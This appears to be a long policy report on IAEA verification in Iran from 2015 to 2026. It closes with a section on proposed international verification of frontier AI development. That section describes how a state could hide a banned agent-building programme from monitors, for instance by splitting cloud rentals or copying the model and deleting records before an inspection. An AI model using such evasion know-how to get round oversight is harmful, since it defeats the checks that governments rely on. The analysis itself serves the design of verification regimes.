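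Amano and his head of safeguards, Tero Varjoranta, finally went inside on 20 September 2015. According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), they saw no cylinder, but did see signs of recent refurbishment, an oddly shaped floor and an incomplete ventilation system. Amano said Iranian staff had helped swipe the surfaces for samples. The agency maintained that it had made sure the samples came from the right place and had tracked them afterwards.

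Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but the samples contained no trace of explosives or those chemicals. They did contain two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to indicate nuclear work. Iran also produced an aerial photograph to dispute the agency's satellite pictures. The agency then obtained new images from several sources, which supported its view that a large cylindrical object had been there in the summer of 2000. The agency concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account and that Iran's work at the site had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened.

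The images are the best evidence that the cylinder existed. The samples are weaker evidence against Iran than the agency implied, because rebuilding could have removed traces of stored chemicals as well as traces of experiments. An army may want to hide conventional explosives work from foreign inspectors, so the clearing does not prove that Iran had tested bomb components. But it is hard to see why Iran would do all this to an ordinary store just after inspectors had asked to see it. Iran also did not claim that the building had held a chamber for nanodiamonds, which would have explained both the cylinder and Danilenko's presence. The agency had good reason to disbelieve Iran's explanation, but it could not show that the states' explanation was right. If the original tip had identified the building, inspectors might have settled the matter in 2005, when Iran was still letting them into Parchin.

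### The leaked graph

In November 2012 the Associated Press published a graph that it said suggested Iranian scientists had simulated a 50-kiloton nuclear explosion, more than three times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Officials from a country critical of Iran's nuclear programme had given the AP the graph to strengthen the case for halting the programme. The AP linked the graph to the computer modelling that the IAEA had described a year earlier.

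The graph had one curve for the energy released over time and another for the power. Power is the rate at which energy is released, so the area under the power curve should equal the total energy, in this case 50 kilotons. The physicists Butt and Dalnoki-Veress (2012) noticed that the curves did not agree. The Washington Examiner's *Supposed Iranian nuke graph off; UN still worried* reported that the true yield would have been far greater than that of any bomb ever made, and quoted the physicists calling the graph "either slipshod analysis or an amateurish hoax".

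Robert Kelley, the former inspector, also dismissed the graph in Common Dreams' *Fake AP Graph Exposes Israeli Fraud and IAEA Credulity* (2012), calling it a student exercise in integration with "some meaningless numbers" attached. Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told IPS that he suspected someone had adapted it from published literature. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is AP's "Iranian Graph" Explosive News?*, David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security doubted that it was part of a blueprint for a weapon. But he also disputed Butt and Dalnoki-Veress's criticism, as they acknowledged in WMD Junction's *A Graphic Distraction*.

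None of this proves that the graph was a forgery. A beginner in a real weapons programme might also copy a published curve and get the units wrong. But the leak made the IAEA's evidence on modelling look worse, because the graph was the only piece of it that most people had seen. Mark Hibbs, a nuclear analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, concluded from conversations with well-placed people that the agency had probably examined the graph before the leak and debated whether it was genuine. In *Intel Inside* (Hibbs 2012), he approved of Amano's refusal to confirm or deny this. The refusal protected the agency's sources, but it also kept Amano from telling the public whether his staff had already discounted the graph.

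### The dispute over "intelligence-driven" safeguards

The leak came during a broader argument about how the agency decided what to inspect. For years, the type of facility and the material in it had largely determined how often inspectors visited. The agency was now extending its "state-level concept", under which staff would consider a country's nuclear activities as a whole, work out how it could obtain material for a bomb, and concentrate on the most important routes. They would use all relevant information, including information from third parties.

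The agency's advisers had called this "information-driven safeguards", a term they meant to be neutral. Russian diplomats changed it to "intelligence-driven". *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (Mayhew, 2021) found that the agency stopped using its own phrase after 2011.

Member states first seriously challenged the concept at the Board's meeting in June 2012. Russia later accused the secretariat, the agency's staff, of making decisions "behind closed doors". Mayhew thinks the timing had several causes. The Board had found Syria in breach a year earlier, largely on the basis of American intelligence, and some members had not realised that the agency used such information or were uncomfortable with it. The agency had also begun to describe its new methods in more detail, which made an old policy look new. Some states feared that the agency would use the concept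 to claim the Additional Protocol's powers in countries that had not accepted it.

Russia had more specific grievances. According to Hibbs, it disliked how the agency had handled the information about the former Soviet weapons scientist, and American intelligence about Iran's secret enrichment plant at Fordow had surprised Russia in 2009. Russia worried that bad information could give the United States an excuse to interfere in countries where Russia had allies. Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador, told the Board that Western countries were using Iran's case as a pretext to get into the "national security domain" of developing countries. The Carnegie Endowment reported that the agency had to clarify whether its investigation of Iran was a trial run for methods it would later use routinely elsewhere.

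Member states asked for an explanation in September 2012, and Amano replied the following August. The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) promised that the agency would base its conclusions on its own findings. It listed six factors, such as a state's nuclear industry and its cooperation with inspectors, that could affect how the agency treated that state, and it ruled out political factors. The complaint centred on third parties, but the 11-page paper mentioned them only in passing. Mayhew calls the reaction "vitriolic". Senior officials made matters worse by contradicting one another at the Board about whether two of the main terms meant the same thing.

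Varjoranta, who took over the safeguards department that October, spent much of the next year answering governments' questions. The IAEA's resulting *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) runs to about 60 pages and explains how staff check outside information. Specialists first judge whether the source is credible, whether the technical details are right and whether the matter concerns safeguards. A team responsible for the country then compares the information with everything else the agency knows. If questions remain, the agency first raises them with the state concerned. Other officials review the team's report, and only staff who need the information for their work can see it.

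The agency stressed that third-party information was a very small part of what it received, compared with around 700,000 entries a year in states' nuclear accounts. But volume is a poor measure of importance, because a single report about a secret site can matter more than thousands of routine entries. The agency also acknowledged that some third-party information had turned out to be "lacking in credibility", which shows that staff do reject tips. It gave no figures and did not explain how staff would discover that two providers had relied on the same source.

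Mayhew reports that the longer document was well received, even by some of the vocal critics, and gives much of the credit to the consultations. Russia was still not satisfied. In October 2014 its representative, Grigory Berdennikov, called the concept "prone to politicization" and wanted assurance that only honest technical analysis would change how often a state was inspected (*Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov*, 2014). The agency went ahead anyway, and by the end of 2019 it had prepared individual plans for 131 states.

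Hibbs supported the new approach because states do cheat and would not pay for many more inspections, but he worried about secret information. Staff who doubt something in a public database can ask the people who run it, whereas sanitised photographs from a government are much harder to authenticate. He thought that in critical cases the agency's credibility ultimately depended on its Director General. ElBaradei had rejected the intelligence on Iraq in 2003, and Amano took "a calculated risk" by publishing the intelligence on Iran. Hibbs is probably right, but this arrangement is precarious because even a Director General who judges the evidence correctly may be unable to show other governments why.

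### The final assessment

On 14 July 2015 Iran and six powers concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The same day, Iran and the agency signed a "road-map" for settling the questions in the 2011 annex, some of which the agency had been asking for ten years. Iran had a month to submit written explanations, and all meetings and visits had to finish within three months, by 15 October.

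The IAEA issued its final assessment on 2 December 2015. It found that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and carried out some separate activities later, but it had "no credible indications" of any after 2009. It judged that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills. The agency had changed its position on several topics since 2011.

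| Topic | IAEA in November 2011 | IAEA in December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Concern about undeclared facilities and material | No sign of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had since declared |
| Bomb designs from the smuggling network | Iran may have received advanced designs | No sign of work directly traceable to them |
| Fast detonators | Few uses outside nuclear weapons | Growing civilian and conventional military use |
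| Computer modelling | Two states reported modelling in 2008 and 2009 | Iran modelled a nuclear explosive before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, but the calculations were incomplete |
| Neutron source | States reported possible experiments, perhaps continuing after 2004 | One indicator weaker than previously thought, and no overall finding |
| Preparations for a nuclear test | Information from one state, including the alleged studies | Nothing new |

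Several of these changes favoured Iran. In 2011 inspectors at a Tehran laboratory had measured 19.8 kilograms less natural uranium than the 270.7 kilograms Iran had declared. This looked worrying because states had said the weapons project had access to kilograms of uranium metal. In 2014 the agency re-examined the figures and decided the gap was within the uncertainty of its accounts and measurements. It also judged that the process in the green salt papers was "technically flawed" and inferior to what Iran's declared programme already had.

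The agency was firmest about the computer modelling, which Iran denied doing. It had noticed that studies supplied by member states shared some wording and numbers with papers that Iranian researchers had published. The same people may have written both, but a forger could also have copied from the published papers, as Kemp suspected someone had done with the leaked graph. The agency did not explain how it had ruled out forgery, so its published evidence does not justify so firm a finding. Its conclusion about the organisation of the work had better support, since Iran had confirmed a significant part of the information on the bodies involved.

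### The Board closes the case

On 15 December the Board unanimously adopted the IAEA's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015), a resolution that "notes" the assessment and "closes the Board's consideration of this item". The Board neither endorsed nor disputed the findings, and it did not ask Iran to answer the remaining questions. It also agreed to end its 12 earlier resolutions on Iran once the agency verified that Iran had taken the first steps required by the July deal.

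Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said the resolution showed that Iran's nuclear programme was peaceful, according to The Iran Primer's *UN Closes File on Iran's Past Nuclear Work*, but the agency had found otherwise about the years before 2004. In *Adoption of the IAEA Board of Governors Resolution on Iran's Nuclear Program*, US Secretary of State Kerry (2015) welcomed the chance to focus on carrying out the deal, which prohibited nuclear weapons work in future.

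Opponents of the deal had good reason to complain that the Board closed the case too early. The deadline came from the diplomacy rather than the needs of the investigation. Iran had refused to discuss some of its modelling because it was military, and had never explained its detonator work of 2000 to 2003. Nobody had told the agency where the cylinder from Parchin was. With the item closed, Iran also had less reason to provide answers. But it had given few while the case was open, and the deal promised inspectors the Additional Protocol's wider access. The Board's resolution also expressly protected the agency's right to investigate undeclared material.

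The opposite complaint was that the agency had vindicated doubtful documents. Iran had always called them forgeries, and in January 2016 it sent the agency a summary of its own assessment, which the agency circulated as *Communication dated 7 January 2016 received from the Permanent Mission* (2016). The agency had assessed the documents together with all its other information and had never published a separate judgement on which were authentic, so outsiders could not tell which ones it had come to doubt. It had no new information on the preparations for a test and drew no conclusion about them. The complaint is therefore stronger against the finding on modelling than against the assessment as a whole.

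More time, and copies of the disputed documents for Iran to examine, might have partly addressed both complaints. The Board chose to close the case, and there was little progress on the questions until Israel seized part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018.

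## The captured Iranian archive, new inspections and two wars, 2018–2026

On the night of 31 January 2018, agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, broke into a warehouse in Tehran's Shorabad district and cut open the safes. In six and a half hours they took 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs holding another 55,000 files, about half a ton in all. According to *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019), published by FDD, a Washington advocacy group critical of the IAEA, Iran had gathered its nuclear weapons records there from across the country after the 2015 deal, and Israel had been watching since early 2016.

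Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced at a press conference in April 2018 that Israel had taken the archive, shortly before the United States left the nuclear deal. Israel shared the archive with the IAEA that year. Israeli officials estimated that their agents had removed only 20 to 50 per cent of the warehouse's contents. Iran kept the rest, and the public has seen only selections from what Israel took.

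### What the archive changed

The archive resolved some of the doubts about the alleged studies. The new files came from a known building, and many were on paper. They included meeting minutes, a physicist's notes on which research to hide, and what FDD calls "deception folders", in which officials recorded what they had told the IAEA so they could stay consistent. They also included plans for an underground nuclear test site, called Project Midan. The tunnel drawing in the alleged studies had suggested such a site.

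American and British intelligence officials considered the files genuine, but their governments were Israel's allies, and anyone who thought Israel had forged the earlier documents could suspect it of forging these too. But the archive also described sites and equipment the IAEA had not known about, which inspectors could check for themselves.

The files also cast doubt on the IAEA's final assessment in 2015 that Iran's weapons work did not go beyond feasibility and scientific studies. They indicated that by 2003 Iran had designed a weapon and planned to make five warheads. Scholars at Harvard's Belfer Center, quoted by FDD, wrote in 2019 that the assessment "unfortunately, was not correct". Iran had long accused the agency of trusting foreign governments' information too readily, but the agency had probably given too little credence to what they told it about how far the work had advanced.

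The archive is weaker evidence about what happened after 2003. FDD argues that the programme continued in a smaller and more scattered form, and cites a memo from that year in which an official insisted that staff numbers "will not decrease". The memo shows what the official intended, but not what the staff did in the following years. The archive also cannot show whether anyone altered the alleged studies on their way to the IAEA. Finding out would require a page-by-page comparison of the two collections, and the agency has not published one.

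### The warehouse at Turquzabad

In September 2018 Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly about a second warehouse, in the Turquzabad district about five kilometres from the first. He called it a "secret atomic warehouse" for equipment and material from the weapons programme, according to Space Daily's *IAEA fends off Israel pressure over Iran*. He said that the Mossad raid had prompted Iran to start emptying it, and that in August Iran had removed 15 kilograms of radioactive material and spread it around Tehran. Iran denied this. The site was a rug-cleaning plant, according to Fortune (2025).

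After the speech, the IAEA would seem to be taking orders from Israel if it sent inspectors at once, but it would give Iran more time to clean up if it waited. Amano replied on 2 October in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano*, without mentioning Turquzabad. He said the agency used all the relevant information it had but "does not take any information at face value", and that it sent inspectors to places "only when needed". Netanyahu's office responded the same day in *PMO on the IAEA Statement 2 October 2018*, saying that there was "no reason to wait" and that inspectors should go immediately with Geiger counters.

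Waiting probably did the agency less harm than Netanyahu's office implied, because satellite pictures appear to show that Iran began clearing the site that summer, before the speech. Inspectors went in 2019 using complementary access, the Additional Protocol's term for a visit to resolve a question, and did not need to demand a special inspection as Blix had in North Korea. Their environmental samples contained particles of processed uranium.

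The agency had good reasons to keep the visits confidential, but for months its silence made it look as if it had ignored the tip. In an August 2019 paper, FDD charged that the agency might be failing to inspect important sites for fear of damaging the nuclear deal. The same paper cited press reports that inspectors had been to Turquzabad several times that year and found radioactive traces.

The particles confirmed only part of what Netanyahu had said. They showed that undeclared uranium had been at the site, but not that there had been 15 kilograms of it or that Iran had scattered it around the city. They also did not show whether Iran was still working on a weapon.

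Iran eventually attributed the particles to sabotage or some other malicious act, as its Permanent Mission to the IAEA states in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Sabotage was conceivable, since Israeli agents had just spent most of a night inside another Tehran warehouse, but it does not explain why Iran had been emptying the building. Iran gave the agency documents to support its claim, but the agency was not persuaded, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran claims Israeli documents expose interference in nuclear talks and European complicity* (2025).

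### Three other sites

The agency's investigation covered three more places. As the Arms Control Association explains, it concerned whether Iran had declared all its nuclear material, as its safeguards agreement required. It did not reopen the question of possible military dimensions, which the Board had closed in 2015. The question of undeclared material was narrower and suited the evidence better, because a sample can show that uranium was present much more easily than it can show what somebody meant to do with it.

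| Site | Visit in this investigation | What the IAEA found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | 2019 | Processed uranium | No credible explanation from Iran |
| Varamin | 2020 | Processed uranium | No credible explanation from Iran |
| Marivan | 2020 | Processed uranium, and signs of explosive experiments | No further questions from May 2023 |
| Lavisan-Shian | None; Iran had razed the site after 2003 | Undeclared work on uranium metal | No further questions from May 2022 |

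Iran at first refused access to Varamin and Marivan. It later said that another country had run a mine and a laboratory at Marivan and contaminated the area. The agency called this "possible", but still concluded that Iran had carried out explosive experiments there with protective shielding to prepare for using neutron detectors.

When the agency stopped asking questions, it did not necessarily accept Iran's account. It had decided in 2022 that Iran should have declared the work at Lavisan-Shian, and in 2025 it again listed the site among those Iran had not credibly explained. It also did not know what had happened to nuclear material from three of the sites.

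In June 2020 and twice in 2022, the Board called on Iran to cooperate. In August 2022 Iran's president, Ebrahim Raisi, said Iran would not return to the 2015 deal until the agency closed the investigation. Iran was treating the inquiry as something to bargain over, perhaps understandably after the diplomatic settlement of 2015.

### The report, the resolution and the attack

In November 2024 the Board asked for a comprehensive assessment. Rafael Grossi, who had become Director General after Amano died in 2019, delivered it on 31 May 2025. According to a catalogue summary, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had cleaned up sites and excluded experienced inspectors, which seriously hindered the agency's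 efforts to verify that Iran's nuclear programme was entirely peaceful. Iran was also the only state without nuclear weapons that was producing uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade.

Governments claimed that the report showed more than this. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of preparing to build a weapon. Iran claimed that the report showed its programme was peaceful, because it had suggested there was no credible evidence of military dimensions (*Iran says latest IAEA report attests to peaceful nature of its nuclear*, from the state broadcaster Press TV, 2025). Neither claim follows from the findings. The structured programme had ended some twenty years earlier, so it did not prove that Iran had a weapons project in 2025. But the IAEA could not verify that Iran's programme was peaceful, so it had not certified that it was.

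The enriched uranium was the more urgent worry, though it showed Iran's capability rather than any decision to use it. Grossi later said the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to make them, but that this did not mean Iran had one.

On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations, for the first time in almost twenty years. The finding concerned undeclared material and questions that Iran had not answered. On the same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June but never went, because Israel began bombing Iran that day.

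The United States joined the attack, which lasted 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. Iran Daily, a state newspaper, reported nearly 1,100 deaths. Iran accused the agency of paving the way for the strikes with its May report, and suspended cooperation in July. The attack began a day after the Board's vote, but Israel could not have prepared an operation of this size in that time. The resolution may have made the attack easier to justify, even though the Board had not authorised force and the agency had not said Iran was building a bomb.

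### Iran's charges against the agency

Iran has made at least two accusations, and they are not equally well supported. One is that the IAEA's findings come from Israel. *Tehran* (2025), from the official news agency IRNA, carried a joint statement by the foreign ministry and Iran's Atomic Energy Organization that fabricated Israeli information had shaped the May report. The investigation did begin with Israeli intelligence, but the IAEA took its own samples at three sites and found uranium in them. Israel's motives don't affect that finding unless somebody planted the uranium, and Iran has not shown publicly that anybody did.

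In June 2025 Iran also said that its intelligence services had obtained a large collection of secret Israeli documents. Foreign ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei said they proved that Israel had imposed its views on the governments negotiating with Iran and that European countries had helped equip Israel's military nuclear programme. bne IntelliNews reported these claims but provided no documents for readers to examine. Even if Baghaei described the papers accurately, they would show that Israel lobbied other governments, not that the IAEA worked for Israel. Iran was asking others to trust secret papers taken from an enemy, much as the United States had done with the alleged studies.

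The other accusation is that the agency's information reaches Iran's attackers. In December 2025 Iran Daily published an argument that the safeguards agreement made no specific provision for wartime, and that whatever inspectors learned would go to the Board and then be passed on. In November 2026 Iran told other member states that the United States, as a Board member, could use inspection data to plan strikes, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

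No public evidence establishes that the agency gave anyone targets. The attackers did not need its help to find Iran's main enrichment plants, which had appeared in published reports for years. Iran still has reason to worry that the agency's information could help future attackers. American and British planners probably benefited from UNSCOM's work when they chose targets in Iraq in 1998. The agency's confidential reports on Iran also leak quickly, though they contain far less than an inspector's notebook. Reuters and the Associated Press both saw one on 13 November 2026, the day the agency circulated it to member states.

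A week earlier the US military had offered up to $20 million, and possible relocation, for information about Iran's nuclear "facilities, equipment, and associated personnel", as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Slams US’s ‘Repugnant’ $20Mn Reward for Nuclear Info* (2026) reported. Iran protested to the agency and asked it to protect the confidentiality of its work. The offer suggests that the United States lacked information it wanted, so it gives little reason to think inspectors had been supplying it. But if inspectors return, some of them will know things for which the United States is publicly offering large rewards.

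The agency has mostly answered by asserting its impartiality. Grossi told the Board in June 2025 that the agency was playing "an important, impartial part". Three days later, the Board passed a resolution commending the "professional, independent and impartial efforts" of Grossi and his inspectors, but the governments that drafted it were the ones Iran accuses of using the agency. Iran cannot learn from such assurances who would see a particular piece of information or how the agency would trace a leak.

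If Iran showed inspectors its enriched uranium in a tunnel, they would need to know exactly where it was to measure it and seal the containers. The Board would need to know only how much there was and whether any was missing, so the agency could report the quantity and share the location with only a few staff. That would reduce the danger but not remove it, since Iran would still have to trust those staff, and the United States and Israel might find the tunnel by watching where the inspectors went.

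### A brief return and a second war

Some inspections resumed after the 2025 war. Inspectors could visit only the Bushehr nuclear power plant until Iran and the agency reached an agreement in Cairo on 9 September. By November they were back at many of the facilities that had not been bombed, Grossi told the Board (IAEA, 2025). The bombed sites stayed closed to inspectors. On 20 November the Board demanded that Iran provide precise accounts of its nuclear material "without delay", and Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, blamed the attacks for the situation.

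On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. They killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and struck military commands, air defences, missile sites and airfields. Nuclear facilities were also hit during the war, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

In mid-June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum that set out, in principle, how to end the war. On 22 June US Vice President JD Vance announced that Iran would let inspectors return, calling it "a major milestone". Iran's foreign ministry contradicted him the next day, saying it had no plans for inspections of the damaged sites (Naharnet, *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect bombed nuclear*, 2026). A day later Grossi said that inspections would go ahead and that the two sides were working out the details (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to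 Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026), but Iran's account of its intentions proved accurate.

In August the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, Mohammad Eslami, said inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until a protocol for wartime inspections was approved, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). A protocol could usefully cover the safety of inspectors and the handling of sensitive locations, but making it a precondition also lets Iran postpone inspections for as long as the negotiations last.

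In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The referral was largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", citing Grossi's view that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026). Najafi replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

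The two governments that bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and whose leaders still threaten to bomb them again, are poorly placed to complain that Iran will not show inspectors what survived. But Iran's safeguards agreement remains in force, and Iran says it is committed to resuming full inspections once conditions allow. Its refusal also makes it harder to refute the claim that it is hiding material for a bomb.

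### What the IAEA can verify now

The agency's only inspections in the latest quarter were at Bushehr, from 12 to 15 September 2026. The reactor there runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent and has never been the main concern.

The IAEA's estimate of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025, the day the first war began. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. After almost a year and a half without access, the agency cannot establish its amount, form or location, and in its November report it called this "a matter of proliferation concern", according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack. The agency offered to return at short notice and suggested beginning with "technical and gradual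 measures".

Some of this loss predated the bombing. Iran had stopped many of the checks under the 2015 deal by 2021, and in June 2022 it decided to remove the agency's surveillance equipment. The IAEA (2025) reported that, as a result, it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made and of Iran's heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and could not restore that knowledge. Even if Iran opened every bombed building, inspectors could not be sure how many centrifuges might be elsewhere.

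The agency can still study commercial satellite images and receive intelligence from governments. It probably needs that intelligence more than it did in 2018, but the governments with the most to offer include the two that attacked Iran. Without access, inspectors also cannot test what they are told. At Turquzabad they could at least visit the building and take samples, but the agency does not know exactly where the new enrichment plant at Isfahan is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in a tunnel network at Isfahan that had been among the targets in 2025, but a senior diplomat said its location was unknown (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

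## Proposals for an AI monitoring body and the intelligence it would depend on, 2023–2026

The IAEA still has a legal right to inspect Iran's bombed sites, even though Iran keeps the agency's inspectors out. As of early December 2026, no international body has a comparable right to inspect AI developers. National authorities and the European Union carry out audits, but their rules rely partly on companies' own reports. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, concludes that self-reporting cannot replace outside verification.

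On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, joined by the European Commission, asked UN members to consider creating a body to set standards and verify compliance. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc (2026), *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, thought an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control (Lenta.ru (2026), *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*). Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders could verify and audit limits on the most advanced AI. Karoum (2026), in *AI Needs an Accountability Architecture*, proposes a seven-step plan.

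### Who would supply intelligence and who would see it

An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) described ten ways to check compliance. Some, such as remote sensing, customs data and financial intelligence, need no help from the inspected state.

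The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than humans, discussed the role of intelligence in much more detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, with a technical body under it. Any party could send intelligence to the technical body's Information Consolidation division. Individuals could report anonymously, and member states would offer them asylum. The draft neither requires anyone to spy nor gives the technical body its own spies, because it assumes that governments will watch one another anyway.

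A credible tip could lead to a challenge inspection, in which the host country must open a suspected site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 a year. But the council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could block one on its own soil. The draft also allows any party to sabotage or bomb a facility as a last resort if there is "credible evidence" of prohibited work. The council would review the attack only afterwards, so no member could veto it.

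Another clause requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, specifying that it "does not filter or withhold information" from either. This is almost the opposite of the Amorim panel's one-way rule. If an engineer in Shanghai told Japan about a hidden data centre and Japan reported this to the technical body, the report would go to China. The draft also promises to protect whistleblowers' identities, which conflicts with withholding nothing. The clause has a political purpose, since Scher and colleagues believe that Washington and Beijing will trust only their own analysis. But it would probably lead a careful provider to share its intelligence privately with Washington and not with the technical body.

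*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats national intelligence as one of six largely independent "layers" for checking projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Three layers use equipment built into or attached to the chips. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. The paper leaves spying to states because they have decades of experience, and because an international agency with permission to spy would expose every state to new risks. It suggests that a country with weak intelligence could trust the United States and China to catch each other cheating.

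Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an independent inspectorate would lack the major powers' intelligence, and say only that sharing it may help. They do not try to settle which organisation should do the checking. They suggest responding to ambiguous evidence by first asking for clarification, and then investigating, demanding more intrusive checks, temporarily shutting down computers or imposing partial penalties.

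Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect less from intelligence. They think satellites and spying can reveal a country's broad activity, such as its investment in chips and power, but not reliably what its computers are doing. They propose that states install verification equipment in data centres and build a shared data centre, which the states would all check, to run tests without revealing secrets. They think that with serious effort this could make rules for data centres verifiable within a few years. The equipment would monitor only declared data centres, so someone would still have to find any undeclared ones.

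*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec 2026) compares the agency's tools with what AI verification would need. The same year, IFP, an American think tank, urged the United States to use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.

### Looking for a hidden programme to build agents

Suppose a treaty allowed AI tools that do limited tasks on request, but banned agents, which plan and act for long periods on their own. Spies looking for a secret programme to develop agents would probably find signs of computing first. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Suppliers' sales records can show where the chips went, though smuggling leaves gaps. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into China.

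An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city. Satellite images can show the transmission lines it needs. A state might disguise the site as another heavy user of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, so the draft suggests inspecting smelters too.

Smaller projects are much harder to detect. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 100 of them running at full speed would reach the limit in 10^7 seconds, or nearly four months, while drawing only about 70 kilowatts. The table gives the draft's ratings of four kinds of evidence for checking other countries.

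| H100 chips | Time to reach the limit | Satellites and aircraft | Power monitoring | Supply records | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Little or no use | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Little or no use | Little or no use | Very useful | Very useful |
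| 16 | 2 years | Little or no use | Little or no use | Very useful | Very useful |

A monitoring body could not tell agents from permitted tools by tracking chip purchases and power use, because developers train both on the same chips. Rented computing reveals a little more, because a cloud company knows who rented its chips and for how long, and patterns of power use may show whether the customer was training a model or running one. But those patterns do not show what the model was for, and a secret programme could divide its rentals among several companies.

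A programme that turns an existing model into an agent might need little training and might buy nothing unusual. Engineers can do this by connecting the model to other software and instructing it to keep working towards a goal. Scher and colleagues define the methods used to create advanced models in a way that excludes prompting, which changes a model's instructions but not the model itself.

Staff movements can suggest what a project is for. The draft estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. If 30 specialists in training models for long, unsupervised tasks left for a military institute, an intelligence agency might notice. But building a permitted tool for writing software could require some of the same people, so their move would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of prohibited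 work.

Genuine internal documents could settle whether a state had built or used a model as an agent. The most useful would be lists of training tasks, tests of how long the system works unsupervised, or a design that lets it act without approval. A leaked copy of the model could be even better because inspectors could test it themselves. They would still have to show that the state had built or used it as an agent, since a permitted model may be able to act as one with a few changes.

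Whistleblowers can explain what a project is for, which monitors cannot learn from chips and power bills. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, though a secret project would use fewer people and vet them carefully. According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Many insiders are evidently worried, but signing a letter is much safer than revealing a state secret. The signatories also said that the companies were close to fully automating AI research. If the companies succeed, a secret project will need fewer people, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers.

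### Evidence without uranium particles

Training an AI model leaves no residue like the uranium particles that remained at Turquzabad after Iran had cleared the warehouse, or the traces of nerve agent that chemical inspectors can look for. An operator could copy the finished model onto a few drives, delete the records and return the chips to permitted work within the 24 hours that the draft agreement allows before an inspection.

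The chips' work goes unrecorded unless someone arranges to keep a record. Baker and colleagues propose that chips or attached devices keep such records, and that inspectors rerun part of the declared work to check that the results match. This could make AI easier to verify than nuclear activity in one respect, because a nuclear inspector cannot repeat a reprocessing campaign to check a state's account of it. But inspectors would need the code and data, and the technical methods still need much development.

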